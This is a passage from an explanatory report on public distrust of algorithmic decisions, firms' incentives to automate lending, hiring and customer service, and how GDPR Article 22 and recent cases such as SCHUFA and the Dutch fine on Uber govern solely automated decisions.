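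Distrust may not disappear as younger people replace older ones. Neither meta-analysis found that participants' average age significantly affected their responses. Esade mentions Ipsos research in which Generation Z reported much more comfort with AI, but young people may feel more comfortable with AI in general without preferring it to a human for a particular decision.

A widely reported failure could also set back acceptance, especially among people with no experience of the system. Participants in the diagram experiment, who watched the tool respond to someone else's prompts, bid less after seeing more failures. They also saw its successes, whereas someone who reads about a family wrongly refused a loan learns nothing about the thousands of applications the model judged correctly.

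For a person who has never dealt with such a model, the report is also a first impression, and early errors tend to reduce trust the most. Loan officers who have watched the model handle hundreds of files would probably regain their trust in it sooner than the lender's customers would.

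## Does competition make organisations automate despite distrust?

Competition often pushes organisations to automate even when some of the people affected distrust the machine, because those people usually don't choose whether to use it. In most experiments on algorithm aversion, the person who distrusts the algorithm also decides whether to rely on it. But when someone applies for a loan, the lender's managers choose the system, and the applicant's distrust matters to them mainly if it loses them business.

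### When automation pays

A lender that replaces its underwriters with a model saves money on every loan but may lose customers who want a person. Automation pays if

s > q × m

where s is the saving per customer, q is the share of customers who leave because of the change, and m is the profit on each customer once the lender has automated.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers and makes $350 on each. Replacing its underwriters with a model would save $50 per customer, raising profit to $400 on each customer who stays. If 10% leave, the lender makes 900 × $400 = $360,000, which is $10,000 more than before. If 20% leave, it makes $320,000, which is $30,000 less than before. The break-even share is 50/400, or 12.5%. Automation can therefore raise profit even if every customer would prefer a person, as long as fewer than one in eight leave because of it.

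That share depends on what rival lenders do. Suppose 20% of the customers would leave for a lender that still uses people. If every rival still uses people, all of these customers can leave, and the lender keeps its underwriters. But if several rivals have already automated, perhaps only 60% of them can find a similar loan from a lender that uses people. Then q is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, and automation is profitable. Once this lender automates, the next lender's unhappy customers have even fewer alternatives. If every lender automates, q falls to the small share of customers who would rather not borrow at all, even though trust in the model hasn't increased.

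Rivals that automate can also pass on their savings as cheaper loans, so a lender that keeps its underwriters loses customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to remove people from decisions.

Automation may stop before it reaches every lender. Customers who leave automated lenders move to the ones that still employ people, so a growing share of those lenders' customers care about having a human decide. These lenders therefore have a higher q than average, and a few of them may do well by not automating.

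### Job applicants and an AI interviewer

People looking for work may already have few ways to avoid AI. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 74.9% of the 1,919 people sampled said that AI had evaluated them before. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded interviews.

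A large field experiment suggests that few applicants object to an AI interviewer strongly enough to drop out. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants knew this.

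| Outcome, as a share of all applications assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Most of the company's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that the AI would lower retention and only 13% that it would raise it. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new workers were no less productive.

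About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, which is a rough field estimate of q. The results in the table include these applicants, so the AI's better results with everyone else more than made up for losing them.

Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those interviewed remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. Many may have picked the AI to get an interview quickly, since it was available at any hour. The AI also called applicants who didn't answer the invitation in time and explained how it worked before asking them to choose, which may have raised its share.

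Applicants who chose a human interviewer did slightly better on the standardised tests, averaging 3.37 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI. The formula gives every customer equal value, but these applicants were worth a little more than average, so an employer competing for strong candidates has more reason to keep human interviewers than q alone implies.

The saving per interview was small. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview cost $1.30 at the lowest of three plausible prices, a saving (s) of $1.18. At the highest price, $3.03, the AI interview would have cost more than the human one. At the highest wages they considered, a human interview cost $6.37 and the AI was cheaper at all three prices. The pressure to automate should therefore be stronger where wages are higher. These figures are adjusted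 estimates rather than the company's accounts, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

### Customers who know they are talking to a machine

Disclosing the use of a machine sharply reduced sales in one study. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. These were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Luo and colleagues report that disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

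This was algorithm aversion with real money at stake, because the chatbot could sell as well as a good salesperson. Customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew it was a chatbot. The effect was weaker when disclosure came later and among customers with experience of AI. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, automation is profitable only if the saving exceeds 80% of the profit on each sale, so a seller has a strong reason to hide its use of a chatbot.

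*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found no such penalty in a randomised trial on 100 websites of an AI sales agent that introduced itself as an AI. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked to the agent bought something or took a similar step, such as making a booking, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to human staff. A conversation with the AI cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

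Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent. The comparison also leaves out visitors who saw the AI label and never sent a message. Those who did write could ask for a person. People who open a chat window while shopping may mind a machine less than people who get an unexpected sales call. Still, a seller can no longer assume that disclosing an AI will ruin its sales.

AI still does worse than people at some kinds of persuasion. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), which Jabarian and Henkel cite, found AI less effective in debt collection calls.

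Customers may also leave because automation has made the service worse. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to search several thousand live events for one they wanted to attend, with a chance of winning tickets. People who could use both menus and an AI chat valued their chosen event about 22% more than those who had only the chat. The chat-only group also spent 26% longer searching. Newer models did no better than an old one. If customers abandon a chat-only site because it is worse, the company loses sales even though those customers aren't showing algorithm aversion.

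### What Klarna restored

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known case of a firm returning to human service, though only partly. Fisher (2025) reports in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* that Klarna had launched an AI assistant that it said could do the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality", and that it would invest in human support.

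The new human support was a trial in which people logged in and worked remotely, somewhat as Uber drivers do. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand existing outsourced agents. They would therefore mostly take work from other people rather than from the AI. Heise's *After AI offensive* points out that Klarna's customers had never had to rely on AI alone. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents.

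Siemiatkowski gave two reasons: quality had dropped, and promising customers that they can always reach a person helps the brand. Neither is evidence that customers distrusted AI even when it served them as well as a person.

Offering a human decision to anyone who asks can also be more profitable than automating every decision or none. The lender that would lose 20% of its customers by automating fully could keep underwriters for those 200 customers and use the model for the other 800. It would then make 200 × $350 + 800 × $400 = $390,000, compared with $350,000 if underwriters handled every loan and $320,000 if they handled none. More people may ask for an underwriter than would have left, but the lender still makes more than it would with underwriters for everyone unless every customer asks for one.

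Under this arrangement the lender automates 80% of its decisions without changing anyone's mind. A large company that automates this way can still employ many people. On Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, a simple chatbot sorted customers' inquiries before people dealt with them, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) puts the number of service workers at about 38,000 by 2024.

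Other companies have tolerated more anger from customers. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) describes customers' frustration with poor replies after the American phone company moved its live chat from staff to AI. This frustration does not show how many customers left.

Surveys are a weak guide to how many customers would leave a company over automation, because respondents can say they would leave without having to do it. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI customer service. More than half admitted trying to get around chatbots, and more than half said they would give an automated system at most three minutes before walking away. Yet 85% said they would probably accept a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

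### Paying extra for a person

Distrust could also persist without holding automation back if companies charge extra for human service. Suppose the lender charges $50 for a human underwriter. If all 200 customers who want one pay, the lender makes $400 on every customer, and the fee discourages people who only slightly prefer a person. Applicants who can't afford the fee get the model's decision whether they trust it or not.

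The law can limit this by making access to a person a minimum standard. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

It isn't clear that many people would pay extra for human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market in simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People working with an AI coding agent designed some of the games, and AI alone designed the others. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the human-designed ones. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. Knowing that a person had designed a game therefore made no detectable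 difference to what buyers would pay.

People played these games for about a minute, and the buyers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier studies in which people valued products more when they could see the human effort behind them, and they accept that familiarity between maker and buyer might create a premium. A premium seems most likely where contact with a person is part of what the customer is buying, as with a therapist, and less likely for a car loan, where most applicants mainly want the car.

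Even where customers pay more to deal with a person, this may not protect many jobs. If AI gets cheaper while wages rise, the extra cost of a person will grow, and fewer customers will pay it.

### Managers who overrule the algorithm

Resistance also comes from managers, who can ignore a system that their employer has bought. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Half the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer.

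Managers often overruled the colour ratings given to job applicants. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating, and found that managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

A manager might overrule the test because of something learned in an interview, or because of a personal liking for the candidate. Hoffman and colleagues represent the value that a manager places on hiring someone as

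(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is whatever else attracts the manager, and k is the manager's bias. Managers with good private information make many exceptions and hire better workers. Managers with a high k also make many exceptions, but hire worse ones. The relationship between exceptions and results therefore gives a clue to which kind of manager is more common.

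Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter employment. In a more direct comparison, Hoffman and colleagues looked at yellow and green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one but hired later. The yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and the green applicants about 14% longer. In the firms that measured output per hour, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions weren't noticeably faster.

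A firm that limited exceptions might therefore gain an advantage over its rivals, but none of these firms removed managers' discretion. Hoffman and colleagues warn that doing so could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. They also expect managers' judgment to be more valuable when hiring for complex jobs.

Taking away discretion can make people less willing to use an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), more participants adopted a pricing algorithm when they could override it. However, they overrode it often, and adoption fell over time with or without that option. An employer can require staff to use a system, but staff may then resist at the next step they control.

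In the interview experiment, recruiters relied less on the interview and more on the language test when the AI had conducted the interview. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, but by only about 7 when the AI had.

Decisions also took longer after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. AI interviews took place sooner, but they did not speed up hiring overall. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI interviews and 19 days with human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

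### What competition leaves in place

Liability can keep people in a process even if no customer would leave. Let L be the extra legal cost per customer that the firm expects if a machine decides. Automation then pays only if

s > q × m + L

Suppose one automated loan decision in 10,000 leads to a $1 million claim that an underwriter would have avoided. The lender's expected liability, L, is then $100 per customer, twice the $50 it would save by automating. When rivals automate, q falls but L does not.

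Even a company that sells AI agents may limit what they do in regulated work. On the financial advice websites in Tannenbaum's trial, the agent could explain services and book consultations but couldn't recommend investments. People can also remain responsible when customers are the ones automating. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that paying subscribers are legally responsible for the calls made by Grok Bot, an AI agent that calls businesses and negotiates bills for them. Customers who have an AI agent call for them may also stop caring whether a person answers.

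Reputation is a weaker protection for human work, because a company can often satisfy people with a small amount of human involvement. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. In the experiments on human and AI judges, people rated a procedure as fair even when the human barely checked the algorithm's recommendation. An employer that cares only about how applicants see it could therefore have a manager spend just a minute or so on each file.

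Professional control does more to keep humans making the decisions, because it lets the people who distrust the machine choose whether to use it. The Ann Arbor hospital that Dawes described stopped using a formula that had outperformed clinicians, and it faced little risk of losing patients to a rival that used it. Courts face even less competition, because a defendant can't take the case to a cheaper or faster court. Judges who distrust an algorithm can therefore keep refusing it as long as the law allows. A car lender's underwriters can be just as sceptical, but their managers can overrule them.

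## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid, and how is it enforced?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids organisations from making solely automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent allows it. When one of these exceptions applies, a person usually has to review the case only if the affected individual asks. Enforcement has been slow. The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine under Article 22 on Uber in August 2026, for conduct that began in 2018.

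### From French law to European law

An early version of the rule appeared in France's data protection law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The law let public bodies and companies use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. France later insisted on a similar rule in European law, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022).

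Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. Each country had to write its own law to implement the directive, and countries interpreted Article 15 differently. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited such decisions, the United Kingdom let people object to them, and Italy combined the two approaches.

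The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 kept the idea of the directive's rule and added explicit consent as an exception.

### One loan refusal, step by step

Suppose a lender uses a model to reject an online application for a €12,000 car loan, and nobody at the lender sees the file. Article 22 covers the rejection only if the rejection meets three conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

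There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU reads it broadly, so a refusal clearly qualifies.

The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. This one is, because no employee took part. If a loan officer had properly weighed the file and could have approved it, Article 22 would not apply.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect because it removes an entitlement. Refusing a loan removes no existing right, but it can have a similarly significant effect, such as leaving the applicant without a car. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. Software that chooses which advertisement someone sees generally falls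 outside Article 22, as PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, notes.

The refusal meets all three conditions, so it is unlawful unless the lender can use one of the three exceptions in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

**Contract.** The lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant. It could argue that it can't otherwise answer 1,000 applications a day. The applicant could reply that lenders used human underwriters for decades, so automation is cheaper but not necessary. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly and asked whether a less intrusive method would work. However, they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software for the initial screening. On that reasoning, the exception becomes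 easier to claim as the number of applications grows, which is also when automation saves the most labour.

EU or national law may authorise a solely automated decision if the law also protects the person's rights. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if the applicant explicitly consents, but consent under the GDPR must be freely given. A box that everyone must tick to apply for a loan is weak evidence of consent. The lender would have a better case if it let applicants choose between an instant answer from the model and an officer's answer in two days. Many applicants might choose the model, just as most applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment chose the AI interviewer.

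If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the applicant writes that a missed payment in the file was the bank's mistake, an officer must consider this but can still refuse the loan. The lender normally has a month to tell the applicant what it has done about the request, and can take two more in complex cases. If the lender relies on a law, the safeguards come from that law, and the CJEU held that they must include at least the same three rights.

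A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision can use these data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest. Bank statements could reveal such information through payments to a clinic or a union, so a lender that relies on the contract exception alone must keep sensitive data out of its model.

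How much human work Article 22 requires depends on which of these situations the lender is in:

| Lender's situation | When a person must look at the file |
|---|---|
| No exception applies | Before every decision takes effect |
| Contract or explicit consent | When the applicant asks |
| A law authorises the decision | As that law requires, and at least when the applicant asks |

The first row is review of every case, and the second is review on request, which takes far less staff time.

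### A ban or a right to invoke?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these words ban such decisions or give people a right they must invoke.

Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that applicants must invoke matters most to a lender that doesn't qualify for any of its exceptions. A ban would require the lender to involve a person in every decision from the start, while a right would let it leave every decision to the model and provide a person only for applicants who object. A ban would also let a regulator fine the lender even if no applicant had complained or suffered harm.

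Thouvenin and colleagues concluded in 2022 that Article 22 created a right that people must invoke, although most scholars thought it was a ban on automated decisions. They pointed to the word "right", which also appears in the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and to the article's place in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". They also noted that organisations must tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If the first paragraph banned such decisions, organisations would have to disclose decisions they weren't allowed to make. Supporters of a ban can reply that the duty concerns decisions that an exception allows. But Thouvenin and colleagues think the drafters would then have referred to the second paragraph, which contains the exceptions.

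The exception for consent is strong evidence that Article 22 is a ban, as Thouvenin and colleagues accept. If it were a right that people had to invoke, anyone content with a machine's decision could do nothing, and the exception would be unnecessary.

Those who read Article 22 as a ban also cite the EU's directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice, which lawmakers adopted on the same day as the GDPR. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Interpreting the two texts consistently supports reading Article 22 as a ban, but their different wording could also mean that lawmakers wanted different rules.

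The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission proposed a rule on measures based on profiling, the European Parliament turned it into a right to object to profiling, and the Council, which represents national governments, replaced that with a rule closer to the one from 1995.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that organisations can break even if nobody invokes it. The court discussed the competing arguments only briefly, but national courts must follow its interpretation.

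The ban is less strict than it sounds, because a lender that can use the contract or consent exception has to involve a person only if the applicant asks. In practice, the ban mainly means that the lender must show that an exception applies before it automates, instead of waiting for an applicant to object.

### How much human involvement is enough?

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person takes part in it, so companies have a reason to add as little human involvement as the law allows. The 2018 guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance similarly requires reviewers to be able to overrule the algorithm and to do so when the case warrants it.

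A clerk who only glances at each loan file fails this test. Other cases are harder to judge. If an officer agrees with the model on 990 files out of 1,000, the officer may be accepting whatever the model recommends, or the model may be right 99% of the time. A regulator would need to know what information the officer saw, how long each review took, and what happened when the officer disagreed.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of evidence in April 2023, when it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said that members of its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court treated the deactivations as solely automated because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.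 A company that relies on human review therefore needs records that show what its reviewers did.

In Ola's case, which concerned smaller decisions, the Amsterdam District Court found in 2021 that Article 22 covered an automated process that declared rides invalid and imposed deductions or fines on drivers. The appeal court then ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud scores in automated decisions about its drivers, and Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares.

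Human review would slow these smaller decisions far more than it slows dismissals. An officer can spend an hour on a driver's dismissal without holding up anyone else, but a passenger won't wait ten minutes for someone to review the choice of driver. If Article 22 covers such a decision, the company's realistic options are to use an exception or make the decision less significant for the driver.

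### When a credit score is already the decision

When a bank buys a credit score from an agency, the agency only calculates the score, and the bank makes the loan without knowing how the score was calculated. In SCHUFA, the CJEU had to decide whether the score itself could be a solely automated decision.

A woman called OQ in the judgment was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it would not disclose which factors it used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

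According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, the dispute was over whether the score counted as a decision, not whether software produced it or whether Article 22 can cover a loan refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. Given that finding, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision with a significant effect on the applicant, because the banks drew "strongly" on it.

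The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant. The bank might have to, but usually couldn't because it didn't have the information.

Involving a bank employee therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside the ban. If the bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as a decision even though an employee sends each refusal. But the CJEU gave no percentage, and it is unclear whether the score would still count if the bank refused 600. The bank can reduce the legal risk by giving the score less weight and examining more files itself, but this takes staff time. It could also make lending decisions less accurate if the score is better than its officers' judgment.

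SCHUFA could still calculate scores if an exception applied. The CJEU explained in a press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the German court had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated how lenders use a score but not how an agency produces it. The contract exception is also uncertain, because an agency normally has no contract with the applicant. An agency might argue that the lender's contract is enough, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data.

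Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### What the applicant can learn

People can't effectively contest a score if they don't know what produced it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

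According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the dispute began when a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the check nor properly explained why it could not. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the agency must disclose.

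The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough, because CK could not learn from it how the agency had used her data.

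The CJEU suggested that an agency might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could write, for example, that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month or missed one fewer payment. In Henning and Langenbach's German experiments, explanations of this kind were among those that made automated decisions seem fairer. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it.

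A credit agency can't refuse to explain a score merely by claiming a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the individual's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The applicant may then wait months for the explanation.

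Explaining decisions could take a lender less time than reviewing them. Software can calculate how changes in income or debt would affect a simple score and put the result in a letter within seconds. This is harder with complex models, because a short explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its result. The ruling therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer models they can explain, but it doesn't require them to decide more slowly.

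### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for breaking the ban on solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

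Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It could flag a driver for suspected fraud if the driver seemed to take needless detours to raise the fare, or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. The authority found that the software then suspended the driver's account automatically. Low ratings also led to automatic suspensions and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

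*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". This case is therefore simpler than the one before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which had to judge how much Uber's reviewers contributed. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. That means reviewing every decision before it takes effect, because a driver who asks for a review after being suspended has already lost income.

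Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in the Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that humans reviewed cases before any permanent deactivation for fraud. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber also says it discontinued the policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

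If the figure of 126 is right, an hour of human review for each deactivated driver would have taken only 126 hours in the whole year, or about three weeks of one employee's time. Suspensions for suspected fraud are a harder case because there may be more of them and a delay could let the fraud continue.

The authority fined Uber 46% of the maximum. Fines for breaking Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. Sterling describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta for transferring data to the United States.

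### What years of delay do to the rule

The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took to the French authority in 2020. The authority passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The fine came about six years after the complaint and eight years after the earliest conduct it covers.

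Going to court can also take years. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, and then returned the case to the German court.

Delay weakens deterrence because a company keeps saving money while it breaks the rule. Leaving aside damage to reputation, breaking the rule pays if

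s × T > p × F

where s is the yearly saving, T is the number of years before the company has to stop, p is the chance of a fine, and F is its size.

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applications a day can't use any exception. Reviewing every case would take 167 hours a day. At €40 an hour and 250 working days a year, skipping review saves about €1.67 million a year. If the fine would be €20 million and the lender would have to stop after one year, breaking the rule saves money on average only if the chance of a fine is below about 8%. If the lender could continue for five years, that threshold rises to about 42%.

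The chance of a fine seems low. According to the Board's statistics, cited by PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023. These cases cover every kind of data protection problem, many of them minor, so the chance is presumably higher for a large company that systematically breaks Article 22. Courts may also reduce or annul fines. The same article cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

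The Dutch authority based Uber's fine on its 2025 turnover, three years after the conduct ended, so a company that grows during a long investigation may face a larger fine. The fine does not compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action against Uber.

Uber changed its practices before it was fined. Both the company and the Board report that the conduct has stopped, but they don't establish why. The complaint, the investigation and the drivers' lawsuits could all have contributed, and Uber may also have had business reasons. If companies add human review once an investigation begins, the rule has some effect years before any fine.

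Slow enforcement gives bolder companies a competitive advantage, because they can automate for years before anyone stops them, while cautious rivals may hold back from the start. The advantage is greater if the bolder companies use those years to win customers. Later cases could move faster now that the CJEU has settled whether Article 22 is a ban and whether a score can be a decision. But the European Commission has proposed changing the article, which could reopen some of these questions.

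Review on request is also weak because people have to know they can ask for it. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The lender in the example may therefore receive few requests, even if many applicants would want a person to look at their case.

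The authorities can also look for violations without a complaint. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 joint action, in which participating national authorities examine the same subject in their own countries. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision, so employers that let software reject applicants are an obvious target. An authority could formally investigate these systems while they are in use, or it may only send employers a questionnaire.

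## Are legal rights to a human decision spreading or shrinking?

Legal rights to a human decision are shrinking in general data protection law and spreading in laws about particular decisions, such as firing a worker or refusing to pay for medical treatment. The United Kingdom dropped its general ban on solely automated decisions in February 2026, and the European Union is considering a change that would make its own ban easier to avoid. California has passed a law that stops employers from leaving dismissals entirely to software. The loosened rules cover far more decisions than the tightened ones, so together the changes probably allow more automation.

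### Five legal designs

Laws on automated decisions differ mainly in what happens when the affected person does nothing. For a car lender whose model could settle every application, the main designs work like this:

| Design | What the lender must do |
|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Have a person decide, unless the lender can show that an exception applies |
| Review of every case | Have a person look at each decision before it takes effect |
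| Review on request | Let the model decide, and have a person look again if the applicant asks |
| Opt-out | Let the model decide, unless the applicant has refused this |
| Notice only | Tell applicants that a model decides |

The table runs roughly from the most restrictive design to the least. The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR often reduce its ban to human review on request, so a duty to review every case without exception can be stricter than a ban.

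The opt-out ranks below review on request as a restraint on automation because people often have to opt out before they know the result, when few have a reason to. Someone who has just been refused a loan has a much better reason to ask for a human review. But if a lender had to put a clear opt-out box on its application form, more people might tick it than would ever appeal, in which case the opt-out would restrain automation more than review does.

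### The UK moves to review on request

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended abolishing it, and ministers consulted on the idea but rejected it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

A British lender can now automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interest in running a lending business. Previously it needed a contract, explicit consent or a special law. Article 22C requires the lender to tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

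Article 22B still bars firms from using sensitive data in a solely automated decision without explicit consent, unless a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

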